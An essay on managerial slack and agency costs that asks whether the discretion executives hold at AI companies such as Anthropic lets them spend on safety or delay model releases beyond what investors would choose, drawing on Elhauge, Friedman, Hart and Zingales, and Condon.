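# Managerial Slack and Safety Restraint at AI Firms

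## Owners, managers and the cost of delegation

Managerial slack is the room a company's managers have to depart from what its investors want without being stopped, sued or dismissed. Economists and lawyers have mostly treated it as a problem, since managers can use it to coast, overpay themselves or spend other people's money on things they like. At companies that build advanced AI, it may also be useful. Some executives there believe the technology could cause a catastrophe, and guarding against one can be expensive. The same slack that lets an executive buy a corporate jet also lets an executive spend more on safety than investors would choose, or hold back a product investors want released.

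### Ownership without control

Investors delegate because a large company usually needs more money than one person has, and because having money to invest does not mean someone can run a railroad or an AI laboratory. Fama and Jensen (1983) attribute the survival of this arrangement partly to specialization, in which some people manage and others bear the financial risk. Investors can spread their savings over many companies so that no single failure hurts them much, but they then have little reason to watch any one company closely.

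In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, the economist Gardiner Means (1931) sorted the 200 largest US railroads, utilities and industrial companies by who had the power to choose the board of directors. By his estimate, managers held that power at 44% of the companies, which owned 58% of the group's wealth. People owning half or more of the stock controlled only 11% of the companies. He admitted that many of these classifications were "careful guesses". At the Pennsylvania Railroad, the extreme case, the largest shareholder had 0.34% of the stock and the top twenty together had 2.7%. A shareholder that small can ignore the annual meeting, cast a vote that counts for almost nothing, or sign a proxy, which hands the vote to a committee picked by management. Management can then more or less appoint its own successors.

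Shareholders did sometimes revolt. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr. held 14.5% of the votes in Standard Oil of Indiana, but he still had to wage an expensive public campaign to remove its chairman. Means wondered whether anyone with less money and prestige could have succeeded. In 1932 Means published a book on the subject with the lawyer Adolf Berle, and "Berle and Means" has been shorthand for the separation of ownership and control ever since.

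Means also remarked that control could conceivably exist with no ownership interest at all. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set out such a structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. The holders of two special classes of share, neither of which carries any right to profits, will together decide who sits on the board.

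### Agency costs

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, gave the problem its modern form. When one person (the principal) hires another (the agent) to make decisions, and both look after their own interests, the agent will not always decide as the principal would wish. They defined agency costs as the sum of three things:

- monitoring costs: what owners spend on watching and constraining managers, through audits, budget limits, operating rules and pay schemes;
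- bonding costs: what managers spend on assurances to owners, for instance by accepting contractual limits on their own powers;
- residual loss: what owners still lose because managers' decisions differ from those that would serve owners best.

A founder who owns the whole company and spends a dollar of its money on a nicer office is a dollar poorer. Once outsiders own 5%, the same dollar costs the founder 95 cents, so the founder keeps spending until the last dollar brings only 95 cents' worth of enjoyment. A founder who owns just 10% loses only ten cents for each dollar spent. Jensen and Meckling's examples of such spending include office furnishings, charitable contributions and "a larger than optimal computer to play with". They thought the more serious danger was probably that a manager with a small stake would stop bothering to look for profitable new ventures.

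Owners can push back, but pushing back costs money too. Suppose a company would be worth $100 million if its manager did exactly what the owners wanted, and that an unsupervised manager would reduce this by $10 million. Audits, controls and assurances limit the damage, each further million achieving less than the last:

| Spent on monitoring and assurances | Loss that remains | Total agency costs |
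|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1 million | $6 million | $7 million |
| $2 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| $3 million | $3.25 million | $6.25 million |
| $4 million | $3 million | $7 million |

Owners who care only about money should stop spending at $2 million, because a third million would save them only $750,000. They knowingly leave the manager $4 million of slack, and the company is worth $94 million.

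The founder bears the $6 million loss, at least if buyers of the shares anticipate it. They will pay $47 million for half the company, and the founder's remaining half is also worth $47 million. More generally, let V* be the company's value under a sole owner and V′ its value once outsiders hold a fraction 1 − α. Buyers pay (1 − α)V′ and the founder keeps shares worth αV′. These add up to V′, so the founder bears the whole fall from V* to V′. The founder therefore has good reason to offer investors every audit and restriction that saves more than it costs, and will sell shares only if raising the cash is worth more to them than the loss.

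For this reason Jensen and Meckling refused to call agency costs wasteful. The costs look inefficient only when compared with an imaginary world in which obedience is free, just as the cost of iron ore looks inefficient only when compared with a world in which ore is free. They did not expect competition to eliminate agency costs, since a company's rivals have managers too. They expected the costs to be highest where a manager's knowledge is specialized to the company, performance is hard to judge and a replacement is hard to find.

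Law and finance offer several ways to narrow the gap between managers' choices and investors' interests. These are forms of investor alignment, meaning any device that ties managers' choices more closely to investors' financial returns.

- A board of directors hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves major decisions, so that the people who propose a plan are not the only ones who judge it.
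- Shareholders vote on who sits on the board.
- Shareholders can sue directors who breach their duties, although under the business judgment rule courts seldom second-guess an informed decision made in good faith.
- Pay in shares or share options makes managers richer when the share price rises.
- In a takeover, an outsider who thinks a company could earn more buys it and can replace its managers.
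- Activist investors buy a minority stake and campaign for changes, counting on larger funds to vote with them.

Several of these devices are stronger now than they were in Means's day. *Will the Real Shareholder Primacy Please Stand Up?*, a book review in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that individuals made up roughly two-thirds of the shareholder base in 1979, that institutions such as mutual funds now make up more than 70%, and that better disclosure has made executives easier to monitor. The reviewer concludes that little remains of whatever slack once let managers favor anyone but shareholders. That conclusion is about public companies in general and may not apply to a company whose founders or a trust hold the decisive votes.

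### Harm to people outside the company

The accounting so far covers only people who have a contract with the company. External harm is harm to people outside the firm for which the firm does not pay. Courts can make a company pay for some of the damage it does, but limited liability caps the amount, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested.

Limited liability exists for a sensible reason. Without it, as Jensen and Meckling pointed out, each shareholder would need to keep track of the company's debts and the other shareholders' wealth. A bank that lends to the company can charge extra interest for the risk of not being repaid, but people living downwind of the company's factory have no way to charge for the risk they bear.

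*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) examines how limited liability affects precautions. It begins with a single wealthy shareholder whose company could face claims larger than its net worth. That shareholder does best by spending too little on preventing accidents. A hazardous business can also be worth owning even when it makes society poorer, so too much money flows into hazardous industries. Companies could end up either too large or too small, since expanding also gives victims more assets to claim. But Hansmann and Kraakman expect companies to grow too large when there is a small chance of damage far beyond the company's value and expansion raises the chance of an accident faster than it raises output. Their example is the kind of disaster that struck Bhopal, India, where a pesticide plant leaked toxic gas in 1984.

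Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. Shareholders can lose at most their $100 billion, so their expected loss is $100 million, one percent of the total. A precaution that removed the risk for $1 billion would be well worth its price to the public, but it would be a poor investment for shareholders even if courts awarded damages in full. Shareholders might also suffer in the disaster like everyone else, but selling their shares beforehand would not protect them from that.

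LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, adds that no generally applicable law requires companies to hold a minimum amount of capital or buy liability insurance, and lists AI among the technologies that can cause ever-larger disasters. LoPucki is campaigning for a change in the law, and defenders of limited liability answer that companies rarely leave their victims uncompensated. Even if they are right, the record consists of accidents that companies and their insurers could afford, so it is poor evidence about a loss too large for any company to pay.

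AI developers acknowledge that losses of this kind are possible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported Anthropic's warning to prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the filing contains little about the risks to the rest of the population, and called for a second prospectus to cover them. The imbalance is hardly surprising, since a prospectus is meant to inform people who may buy shares. But the risks the filing emphasizes match fairly closely the losses that managers will weigh if they work only for investors.

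### What restraint costs an AI company

An AI company exercises restraint when it spends on safety, or when it delays, limits or forgoes the training or release of a model, to lower the risk of serious harm. It might assign researchers and computing power to studying how models go wrong, test a finished model for longer before release, or offer it only to vetted customers. It might also postpone training a more capable model, or train one and never sell it.

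The cost of safety restraint to a firm depends on the form it takes. Safety research uses staff and chips that could have gone toward improving the product, although some of this research also improves the product. Longer testing and restricted access delay revenue. Delaying training may cost the most, since it can also delay every later model that builds on the one delayed.

How much any of this hurts depends on what rivals do in the meantime. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, industry writer Mowshowitz (2026) put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. He called this growth disappointing and connected it with a period when the company's models compared less well with the competition. If he is right, falling behind for a few months is enough to affect sales. He also put the company's commitments to buy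 computing power at roughly $800 billion, and suppliers would probably still expect payment while a model is in testing.

Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core plan as using AI to build better AI, and thinks the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also concludes that it would accept outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. He suspects that the filing understates the company's willingness to pay for safety. That is plausible because the filing is meant to sell shares, but the filing also suggests what the company thinks investors want to hear.

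Some restraint pays for itself by preventing a lawsuit or keeping a customer. The difficult case is profit-sacrificing restraint, which lowers the company's expected long-run value to its investors. The $1 billion precaution above is an example. In Jensen and Meckling's terms it is a residual loss, like the charitable contributions and the oversized computer. A manager who did exactly what investors wanted would not buy it, but one with some slack could. Elhauge (2005), in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest*, argued that managers can use slack to benefit the public as well as themselves. Is the gap between managers and investors only a defect to close, or is it also useful?

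## The argument that managerial slack makes restraint possible

Elhauge thinks the gap is useful. His opening example is a timber company that could earn more by clear-cutting its land. Clear-cutting is legal but widely considered irresponsible, and the managers admit that sparing the trees will never be profitable. Elhauge argues that they may spare the trees anyway, and that society generally gains from letting them. He rejects what he calls the canonical view among lawyers and economists, which holds that the managers should cut. On that view, legislators can ban or tax clear-cutting for everyone if it does more harm than good, and otherwise a company serves society best by making all the money it legally can.

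His case for letting them runs roughly as follows:

1. Even the best possible laws leave some harmful conduct unpunished.
2. Boycotts and other economic pressures do not close the gap.
3. Guilt and other people's disapproval, which he calls moral and social sanctions, close part of it.
4. Shareholders in a large public company hardly feel these sanctions, and those who do cannot easily act together.
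5. Managers feel them much more.
6. On the whole, people disapprove of conduct that society has good reason to discourage.
7. Managers who use their slack to respond to guilt and disapproval therefore make the company behave better than its shareholders would.

Elhauge was writing in 2005 about companies in general, and applying his argument to catastrophic AI risk requires three assumptions he did not make. The first is that an AI company can legally run a serious risk of disaster. The second is that its executives fear the disaster, or at least the blame for it, more than its investors do. The third is that their restraint makes a disaster less likely, which it may not if a rival releases a similar model a week later. If all three hold, an executive with slack might hold back a dangerous model that investors would have released.

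### The gap in the law

Laws are imprecise because legislators and judges have limited information. A broader ban catches more bad conduct but also more good conduct, so the best ban misses some bad conduct. Elhauge doubts that better surveillance would solve this. Even if filming everyone constantly cost nothing, people would lose their privacy and experiment less, and courts would still argue about how to interpret the films. Governments are also slow, and many companies work under several governments at once. He presumes that no court would have obliged an American company to profit from slavery in Sudan, where it was legal until 1924.

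Roe (2005), in *On Sacrificing Profits in the Public Interest*, a comment on the argument, gives the reason that regulators are not omniscient. He writes that companies could further the public interest if they voluntarily filled the gaps in regulation, which leaves open whether they would.

This part of the argument fits AI well. Developers know more about their unreleased models than any regulator does, and the models change faster than statutes. Limited liability leaves another gap, though Elhauge does not rely on it. Even under a perfectly drafted law, no one could collect damages that a company is unable to pay. Elhauge would not object if a government instead banned reckless conduct outright. Where legal penalties are accurate enough, he prefers a general law to a special duty for corporate managers. In his account, slack supplements law, and a country with good AI legislation would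 need less of it.

Customers are unlikely to pay extra for restraint. He imagines furniture that costs $1 less because the wood came from clear-cut land, and buyers who value the damage at $10 per piece. Each buyer still takes the discount, since one purchase will not change how the company treats its forests. Similarly, a business choosing between AI models benefits directly from the more capable one, while its own order barely changes the chance of a catastrophe.

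### Why managers feel more pressure than shareholders

Someone who owns and runs a timber business sees the land it clear-cuts and has to face the neighbors. A shareholder in a large timber company may not know that it clear-cuts, and the neighbors don't know who the shareholder is. Elhauge connects this with the nineteenth-century complaint that corporations have no souls. Even shareholders who care have little reason to act. Selling their shares would mean giving up the profits without stopping the cutting, and studying the company before a vote is almost never worth the time for a single vote. Mutual funds and other institutions hold larger stakes, but they compete for the savings of people who are even further removed from what the company does, and many people who would never buy tobacco shares own index funds that hold them.

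Voting records are consistent with this. Reinhardt, Stavins and Vietor (2008) report in *Corporate Social Responsibility Through an Economic Lens* that shareholders of American public companies proposed 348 resolutions on social and environmental issues in 2005. Of these, 177 came to a vote, and support for such resolutions averaged 10 to 12% of the votes cast. The low support does not prove indifference, since shareholders may have voted no because they thought the proposals foolish or preferred to leave such matters to managers.

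Managers receive the letters, see the protests outside the office, and know what the company is doing. At an AI company, they also learn how a model behaves in testing before outsiders do. Unlike timber investors, who can live far from the forest being cut, AI investors cannot distance themselves from a global catastrophe, and some may want restraint for their own sake. But a small shareholder who fears a catastrophe has the same problem as one who loves forests, because selling the shares will not change the odds of the harm.

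Elhauge treats a shareholder with enough votes to control the company as its manager, because that person is easy to identify and blame, knows what the company does and can change it alone. Other managers should then not sacrifice profits secretly or against the controlling shareholder's known wishes. On this view, pressure for restraint at an AI company with a controlling shareholder has to reach that person, and a worried chief executive who lacks control has no special claim to act.

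### Other people's money

Milton Friedman made the best-known objection in 1970, in a magazine essay arguing that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. He wrote that an executive who cuts pollution further than the law requires or the company's interests justify is "spending someone else's money for a general social interest" (quoted in Butler and McChesney 1999, *Why They Give at the Office*). By this reasoning, an AI executive who holds back a profitable model does the same. Butler and McChesney treat unprofitable corporate charity as an agency cost like any other and deny that it is desirable.

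Friedman's view allows more restraint than his slogan suggests. Reinhardt and colleagues quote a passage in which he said executives should make money within the basic rules of society, including those "embodied in ethical custom". If ethical custom came to condemn releasing dangerous models, an executive who followed Friedman would have to respect it.

Critics of corporate generosity say it unfairly taxes shareholders who never agreed to it. Elhauge replies that calling it a tax assumes shareholders were entitled to the maximum profit, which is the point in dispute. People who buy shares knowing that managers may sacrifice some profit will pay less for them and get the return they should have expected. This is a good reply if buyers know about the possible sacrifice. It is weaker for people who rely on Anthropic's filing if Mowshowitz is right that the filing understates the company's willingness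 to pay for safety.

The other part is that people tend to be generous with money that is not theirs, so managers might give away far too much. Elhauge's main answer is that public-interest spending comes out of managers' perks rather than investors' returns. Suppose shareholders will tolerate profits $50 million below what the company could earn, and the manager already uses up the whole amount on jets, excess pay and long lunches. If she then spends $20 million on a good cause, she has to cut the perks by $20 million, or profits will fall $70 million short and shareholders will intervene. Investors lose $50 million either way, but $20 million of it now goes to the good cause. Since the manager is in effect spending her own money, she also has no reason to be more generous than a sole owner would be.

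The claim depends on total slack being fixed. Elhauge argues that it is, because managers will already have taken as much as they could get away with, and because shareholders notice when profits decline even though they cannot judge individual decisions.

The first of these is hard to reconcile with the rest of his theory. If guilt and disapproval influence managers, they presumably also stop some managers from taking all they can for themselves. An executive too scrupulous to buy a jet with the company's money has slack left over, and may have no qualms about spending it on safety at investors' expense. Such an executive is probably also the most likely to exercise restraint.

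Shareholders' attention to profits constrains managers less at an AI developer than at a mature company. When revenue grows as fast as Anthropic's, outsiders can't say with confidence how much faster it would have grown if the company had released a model two months sooner. They may also mistake a deliberate delay for an ordinary engineering problem. Managers therefore have more slack when their performance is harder to judge.

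The substitution claim is more convincing for a safety team's budget than for a decision to stop training large models. Forgoing a jet might pay for several safety researchers, but no executive has $1 billion in such perks to give up. Executives may also spend on larger things that investors do not want, such as pet research projects or growth for its own sake, and cutting those could free up substantial sums. Even so, investors would probably bear most of the cost of a long delay.

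Elhauge argues that even if slack does grow, managers answer to shareholders who care too little about the public, which counteracts any tendency to be too generous. If the best course for society would cost investors $40 million, a manager who spends $60 million may still do better than one who spends nothing. She would have to overspend by a wide margin before pure profit-seeking became preferable, and he expects competition, the job market, takeovers and shareholder votes to stop her first.

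As evidence, he cites charitable giving. Companies donated 1.0 to 1.3% of their income, compared with 1.9 to 2.2% for individuals, and most of the corporate donations raised profits anyway. These figures should reassure investors, but they are less encouraging for anyone hoping that slack will produce restraint. Reinhardt and colleagues found little evidence that companies sacrifice profits for society. They cite a review of 167 studies that compared companies' social responsibility with their financial performance. Of the analyses in that review, 58% found no significant relationship, 27% a positive one and 2% a negative one. They also warn that sacrifices are very hard to detect, since nobody observes what the same company would have earned otherwise. Still, if managers err, they seem more likely to do too little for society than too much.

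### Hidden and open sacrifices

A manager can sacrifice profits without admitting it. She might say that sparing a forest will build goodwill and pay off eventually, and a court applying the business judgment rule will leave the decision alone. Elhauge calls this latent profit-sacrificing, as opposed to patent profit-sacrificing, where the manager openly says the decision will lose the company money.

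Elhauge thinks the law could not abolish the hidden kind of discretion without costing shareholders more than it saved them, because judges would have to decide what maximizes long-run profit, which they are bad at. He also argues that any single shareholder could sue, so the one who cared least about the public would end up setting the company's standards. *The Inevitability and Desirability of the Corporate Discretion to Advance Stakeholder Interests* (Elhauge, 2021) defends the same position against *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2020), which argues that managers should be allowed to consider other people's interests only where doing so raises shareholder value.

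Donohue, commenting on the argument in *Does Greater Managerial Freedom to Sacrifice Profits Lead to Higher Social Welfare?*, agrees that a duty to maximize profit is unenforceable in practice, because a manager with good lawyers can protect almost any decision by using the right words. This protects more than public-spirited decisions. Reinhardt and colleagues cite Donohue's example of Occidental Petroleum, which in 1989 committed $120 million, a little under half its yearly net profit, to an art museum named after its 91-year-old chief executive, Armand Hammer. A Delaware court held that the business judgment rule protected the decision.

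The museum doesn't fit neatly with the substitution claim, which treats perks and public benefits as separate uses of slack. The public can visit it, but it was also a perk for Hammer. AI executives could similarly fund safety research that supports their own theories or brings good publicity. Reinhardt and colleagues argue more generally that managers' personal tastes steer this kind of spending, so there is no reason to expect the money to go where it would do the most good.

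Elhauge prefers sacrifices to be open, since shareholders can then see what a cause is costing them and vote the manager out if they disagree. He argues that permitting openness therefore reduces slack. But the same risk of removal gives managers a reason to hide their sacrifices. A chief executive who announces that a delay will cost $1 billion and never pay for itself gives investors a reason to replace her. If she says instead that further testing will protect the company's reputation, she will probably keep her job, and she may even be right. Outsiders then cannot tell whether she has sacrificed anything, or whether the model was dangerous at all. Hidden restraint can therefore last longer than open restraint, but it is harder to check and easier to fake. It is also vulnerable to a takeover bid, which puts a price on the cost of the restraint.

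He also proposes that a manager should not make a change that clearly reduces the company's profits by more than about ten percent. This limit is meant to hold managers to what a sole owner might plausibly give up out of conscience. Ten percent was the traditional tithe and the tax code's limit on deductible corporate donations. It also roughly fits the examples published by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that writes influential summaries of the law. In those examples, a company may forgo ten percent of its profits by refusing a computer sale that would damage the country's foreign policy. It may give up three or four percent to keep an unprofitable plant open for its workers, but not more than 25 percent indefinitely.

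He admits that any exact figure is arbitrary and would still leave room for argument. His article cites *Kahn v. Sullivan*, the Delaware Supreme Court's decision on the Hammer museum, as support for the ceiling, because he counts a donation of $50 million against income of $574 million, which is under nine percent. Donohue's figures put the museum's cost at nearly half of net profit.

The ceiling means little at an AI company that is losing money. At one earning $5 billion a year it comes to $500 million, so a delay that cost $1 billion in a year would seem to exceed it. However, Elhauge applies the ceiling only to cuts in existing profits. A timber company that has always spared its trees need not start cutting them, even if cutting them would raise profits by 20%. By the same logic, withdrawing a popular model might exceed the ceiling, but declining to release a better one would not, even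 if the better one were worth far more.

He defends the asymmetry partly by arguing that a company can usually reverse a decision to forgo extra profit. A company that leaves its trees standing, for example, can still cut them next year. But an AI developer that holds back while its rivals train successor models may never recover its position, so its investors have more reason to object.

### When a manager would delay

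A simple rule shows how these considerations combine. It is an illustration and does not come from Elhauge. Suppose that delaying a model would cost investors an amount C in profit. The manager bears a share a of this cost through her own stock and pay. The delay also adds p to the chance that she loses her job, and losing it would cost her L. Let s be what avoiding guilt and blame is worth to her, in money. She delays when

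s > aC + pL

If a delay costs investors $1 billion and the manager's share is 0.1%, she loses $1 million. If the delay also raises her chance of dismissal by 5 percentage points, and dismissal would cost her $100 million, she bears another $5 million in expected cost. She delays if avoiding guilt and blame is worth more than $6 million to her.

A sole owner whom nobody could dismiss would bear the whole $1 billion cost of a delay, and would have to care enough about safety to accept that loss. A manager would mostly be spending other people's money, which is Friedman's complaint. If Elhauge's substitution claim is right, she would have to care more about safety than she otherwise would before choosing to delay, because she would also have to give up perks to keep profits where shareholders expect them. But the perks she could give up are worth far less than $1 billion, so she would still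 lose much less than the owner.

Most of the $6 million comes from the risk of dismissal, which the business judgment rule does not reduce, because it protects managers from lawsuits but not from being fired by the board. Legal permission therefore matters less in this example than job security. *Summary of Discussion on Corporate Social Responsibility and Law* raises the question of whether legal permission matters at all when managers face so many other constraints.

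Society should consider a delay worthwhile when the external harm it avoids is greater than C. This test ignores some complications, such as customers losing the use of the model for a while and rivals possibly picking up some of the lost profit. The manager's rule does not include the external harm, so that harm affects her decision only through s, and only if she knows and cares about it.

Slack lowers the personal cost of restraint for managers, whether or not the restraint benefits society. Suppose the $1 billion delay would avoid $10 billion of expected harm. Society would gain $9 billion, but a manager who values avoiding guilt and blame at $4 million will still release the model. Another manager might face a noisy campaign against a product whose expected harm is only $50 million. If escaping the campaign is worth $8 million to her, she will delay, and society will be $950 million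 worse off.

Strong convictions can overwhelm the rule. Elhauge worries about managers whom ordinary constraints don't reach, such as those about to retire or sell the company, and imagines one who undergoes a religious conversion and wants to donate all the company's assets to her religion. An executive who believes that AI could end the world within a few years may resemble both the retiree and the convert. For such an executive, s is enormous, and L shrinks because a future career matters little to someone who doubts there will be one. Elhauge would want the law to impose firm limits in such cases. Whether those limits would be wise here depends a good deal on whether the executive is right about AI.

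### Whether the pressure follows the danger

The argument therefore needs s to be large when the external harm is large. Elhauge assumes something weaker, that social and moral norms improve conduct on the whole. He concedes that they would make it worse in a racist society, but adds that such a society's laws would too. He answers the complaint that many norms are "dopey" by saying that managers are free to ignore the dopey ones, and that the demands they do yield to are more likely to have merit. He also notes that no society he knows of has ever required all its citizens to maximize their profits, which suggests that people generally expect conscience to do more good than harm.

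How businesses behave on average may be a poor guide to catastrophic AI risk. In his examples, people respond to harm they can see: a manager watches her employees suffer in bad working conditions, or protesters gather outside her office. Critics can share a screenshot of a chatbot insulting a customer, but they have very little to show for a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster until the disaster happens, and the worst disasters may leave nobody alive to assign blame. The pressure therefore has to come in advance, from people who can imagine the harm.

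Elhauge observes that disapproval hurts most when it comes from people whose opinions matter to us, who are usually close enough to hear our side of the story. For an AI executive, those people may well be colleagues and friends, and their opinions could encourage restraint or discourage it. Some colleagues may dread a catastrophe, while others may admire whoever builds the most capable model first, or think that delay will cause deaths by postponing medical advances.

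Visible controversies may also compete with catastrophic risk for the same slack. If total slack is fixed, money spent placating critics of one product is not available for testing the next one. Elhauge describes a trade-off between perks and the public interest, but some public causes will also lose out to others, and those without visible victims seem likely to lose most often.

His best reply is that the alternative would be worse. A manager who gives catastrophic risk a tenth of the attention it deserves still gives it more than an investor who never thinks about it. A legal duty to maximize profit would rule out even that limited attention, except where safety was profitable. This reply is persuasive as long as managers err by neglecting the risk.

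Public-spirited managers may not use their slack for restraint. Suppose an executive is convinced that powerful AI is coming regardless, and that the world will be safer if her company builds it first. She could use her slack to spend more on training larger models than investors would like, and her motives would be as public-spirited as those of an executive who delays. If she has misjudged the danger, a manager who did only what investors wanted would have been safer.

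## Restraint that investors would choose themselves

Investors want some restraint too, and a manager doesn't need slack to do what investors want. Some restraint earns back what it costs the company. Investors may also accept a lower value for one company because they care about the people it could harm, or because they own other companies that a disaster would damage. This restraint could survive if managers followed investors' wishes more closely, and some of it might increase. But to an outsider, it looks much the same as restraint that comes at investors' expense.

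### Restraint that pays

A bank that lets an AI model handle customer accounts has good reason to pay for one that follows instructions and keeps information confidential. Anthropic says in its October 2026 share-sale filing that its safety positioning may attract business customers, but also that its precautions could slow it down against rivals. A company has commercial reasons to include both statements, since the first helps sell shares and the second makes it harder for disappointed shareholders to sue over an undisclosed risk. Neither statement shows whether the precautions are profitable overall.

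Customers reward safety they can notice. They will pay for a model that does not delete their database, but they are unlikely to pay extra for a slightly lower chance of global catastrophe. These two kinds of safety partly overlap, because the same research can make a model more reliable in a bank and less likely to do something disastrous elsewhere. A company that thought only about its customers would do that research, but it might skip tests for dangers most customers will never encounter, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

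Fear of lawsuits also justifies some precautions. Nolan quotes the filing's warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a developer cannot insure itself fully, its shareholders bear more of the cost of a large accident and should want more spent on preventing one. This incentive is limited because limited liability caps shareholders' losses at the value of the company.

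A scandal can also bring stricter laws, so investors may favor restraint that prevents one. Rivals share the benefit, however, and each company would rather the others held back. Governments may even punish restraint. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* that Anthropic warned its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company had already refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. Nolan reports that the company also warned in the filing that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. The refusal may also have attracted customers who agreed with it, so it is hard to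 say whether restraint lost money, even in a case this public.

The difficulty is worse when the benefit is a small change in the odds of an accident. Suppose a delay costs $1 billion and reduces the chance of an accident that would cost the company $50 billion in damages and lost customers. The delay pays for itself if it cuts that chance by more than two percentage points. An executive who thinks it cuts the chance by three points expects a net gain of $500 million, while one who thinks it cuts the chance by one point expects a net loss of the same size. Both would give shareholders the same explanation. If no accident follows, nobody learns who was right, because an accident was unlikely anyway. Fear of AI will probably push executives toward estimates that make the delay look profitable, and they may sincerely believe those estimates.

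Shareholder votes offer one clue to whether restraint benefits the company itself. In *Externalities and the Common Owner*, Condon (2021) observes that concentrated shareholders appear to support climate resolutions less than large institutions do. If cutting emissions were good for an oil company, the people with most of their money in it ought to have been the keenest supporters. The same comparison could be made at an AI developer with both kinds of shareholder, although concentrated holders may vote differently for other reasons, such as loyalty to management. Customers cannot reward restraint they never hear about, so another clue is whether a company holds back where neither customers nor courts would notice, for instance in how it uses an unreleased model for its own research.

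### Shareholders who care about more than money

Friedman wrote that an executive should run the business as its owners want, and assumed that they would generally want to make as much money as possible. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Hart and Zingales accept the duty to owners but dispute the assumption. Some people buy electric cars because they worry about pollution, and they presumably still worry about it after buying shares. Someone who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 worth of pollution would probably want her company to do the same.

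A follower of Friedman would answer that the company should make the money and let its shareholders spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales agree about corporate charity, since shareholders can donate their own dividends, but disagree where the company does damage that is hard to undo. Their example is Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass killings. Shareholders who want fewer killings may achieve less by donating the profits to gun control than by having Walmart stop selling the magazines. The argument seems to apply even more strongly to AI, because shareholders cannot use their dividends to take back a dangerous model once it has been released.

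They set out a simple model of how such a shareholder would vote. A company can choose a clean option, which earns π_clean and harms nobody, or a dirty one, which earns π_dirty and does damage d to outsiders. Each shareholder gives other people's losses a weight λ, between 0 for someone who ignores them and 1 for someone who counts them like her own. She votes for the clean option if

λ > (π_dirty − π_clean) / d

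In their example, the dirty option earns $150 and does $60 of damage, while the clean option earns $100. Going clean costs $50 and prevents $60 of damage, so a shareholder votes for it only if λ is above 5/6. The size of her stake doesn't matter, because they assume that someone who owns a millionth of the company feels responsible for a millionth of the damage and weighs it against a millionth of the profit.

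The rule gives encouraging answers for the two $1 billion delays in the previous section, where managers with slack decided wrongly both times. Any shareholder with λ above 0.1 would vote for the delay that avoided $10 billion of expected harm, and none would vote for the one that avoided $50 million. But shareholders would need to know roughly how much harm to expect, and the company can judge that better than they can.

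In Hart and Zingales's model, shareholders feel responsible only for decisions they take part in. They will hold tobacco shares without qualms, but may vote no if asked whether the company should sell to children. This helps to reconcile the theory with Elhauge's view that shareholders are shielded from moral pressure, because voting exposes them to some of that pressure. It doesn't answer his other objection, that studying a company is rarely worth a small shareholder's time, and the model ignores the effort of voting. Hart and Zingales suggest index funds that promise to vote a certain way on a particular issue, so that an investor could choose a fund once and leave the voting to it.

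Takeovers can override these preferences. Suppose a company is worth $100 if run clean and $150 if run dirty. A bidder who plans to run it dirty offers $120 and announces that once he has a majority, he will force out the remaining shareholders at $110. A small shareholder knows that her decision will almost certainly not affect the outcome. If the bid succeeds, she is better off having sold at $120, and if it fails, she can buy her shares back for $100. So she sells, and so does everyone else, even if most of them would have voted against the bidder's plan. The bidder makes $30. A public-spirited bidder who wanted to clean up a dirty company would lose money, because he would pay $150 for it and end up with a company worth $100.

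Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift". They add that American courts and takeover defenses have made such bids difficult, and that activist investors need other shareholders' votes. They expect some drift to continue anyway, because many directors and fund managers believe the law requires them to maximize financial value, a belief Hart and Zingales consider mistaken.

Competition complicates their conclusion. They consider a company whose only rival has already chosen the dirty option. If the company chooses the clean option, it may lose the whole market to the rival, which could then do more damage than the two companies would have done by sharing the market. They leave open what a decent shareholder should do in this case. An AI developer's shareholders would face this question at almost every important vote.

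### Owners of the whole market

Selfish investors may also want restraint. Many now hold index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list. *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023) cites figures showing that the three largest managers of such funds, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, are together the largest shareholder in 88% of S&P 500 companies. When one of those companies profits by harming another, a fund that holds both loses on the second what it gains on the first.

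Condon argues that an investor like this should curb a harmful company whenever it would lose less on that company than it would gain on everything else it owns. She imagines BlackRock forcing Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%, which lowers their share prices by 20%. BlackRock would lose $6.3 billion on the two oil companies. Using a standard climate model and a 7% discount rate, she estimates that it would avoid $9.7 billion of climate damage to the rest of its portfolio, a net gain of $3.4 billion. She admits that this is a simplification.

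Condon uses the theory to explain real campaigns. By 2019, 360 institutions controlling $34 trillion had pledged to press companies for long-term emissions targets. They usually said the targets would benefit the companies. Condon doubts this in several cases and thinks a plausible business purpose serves as cover, because directors owe their duties to their own company and not to the rest of an index fund's holdings. So investors, like managers, have reasons to describe a sacrifice as good business.

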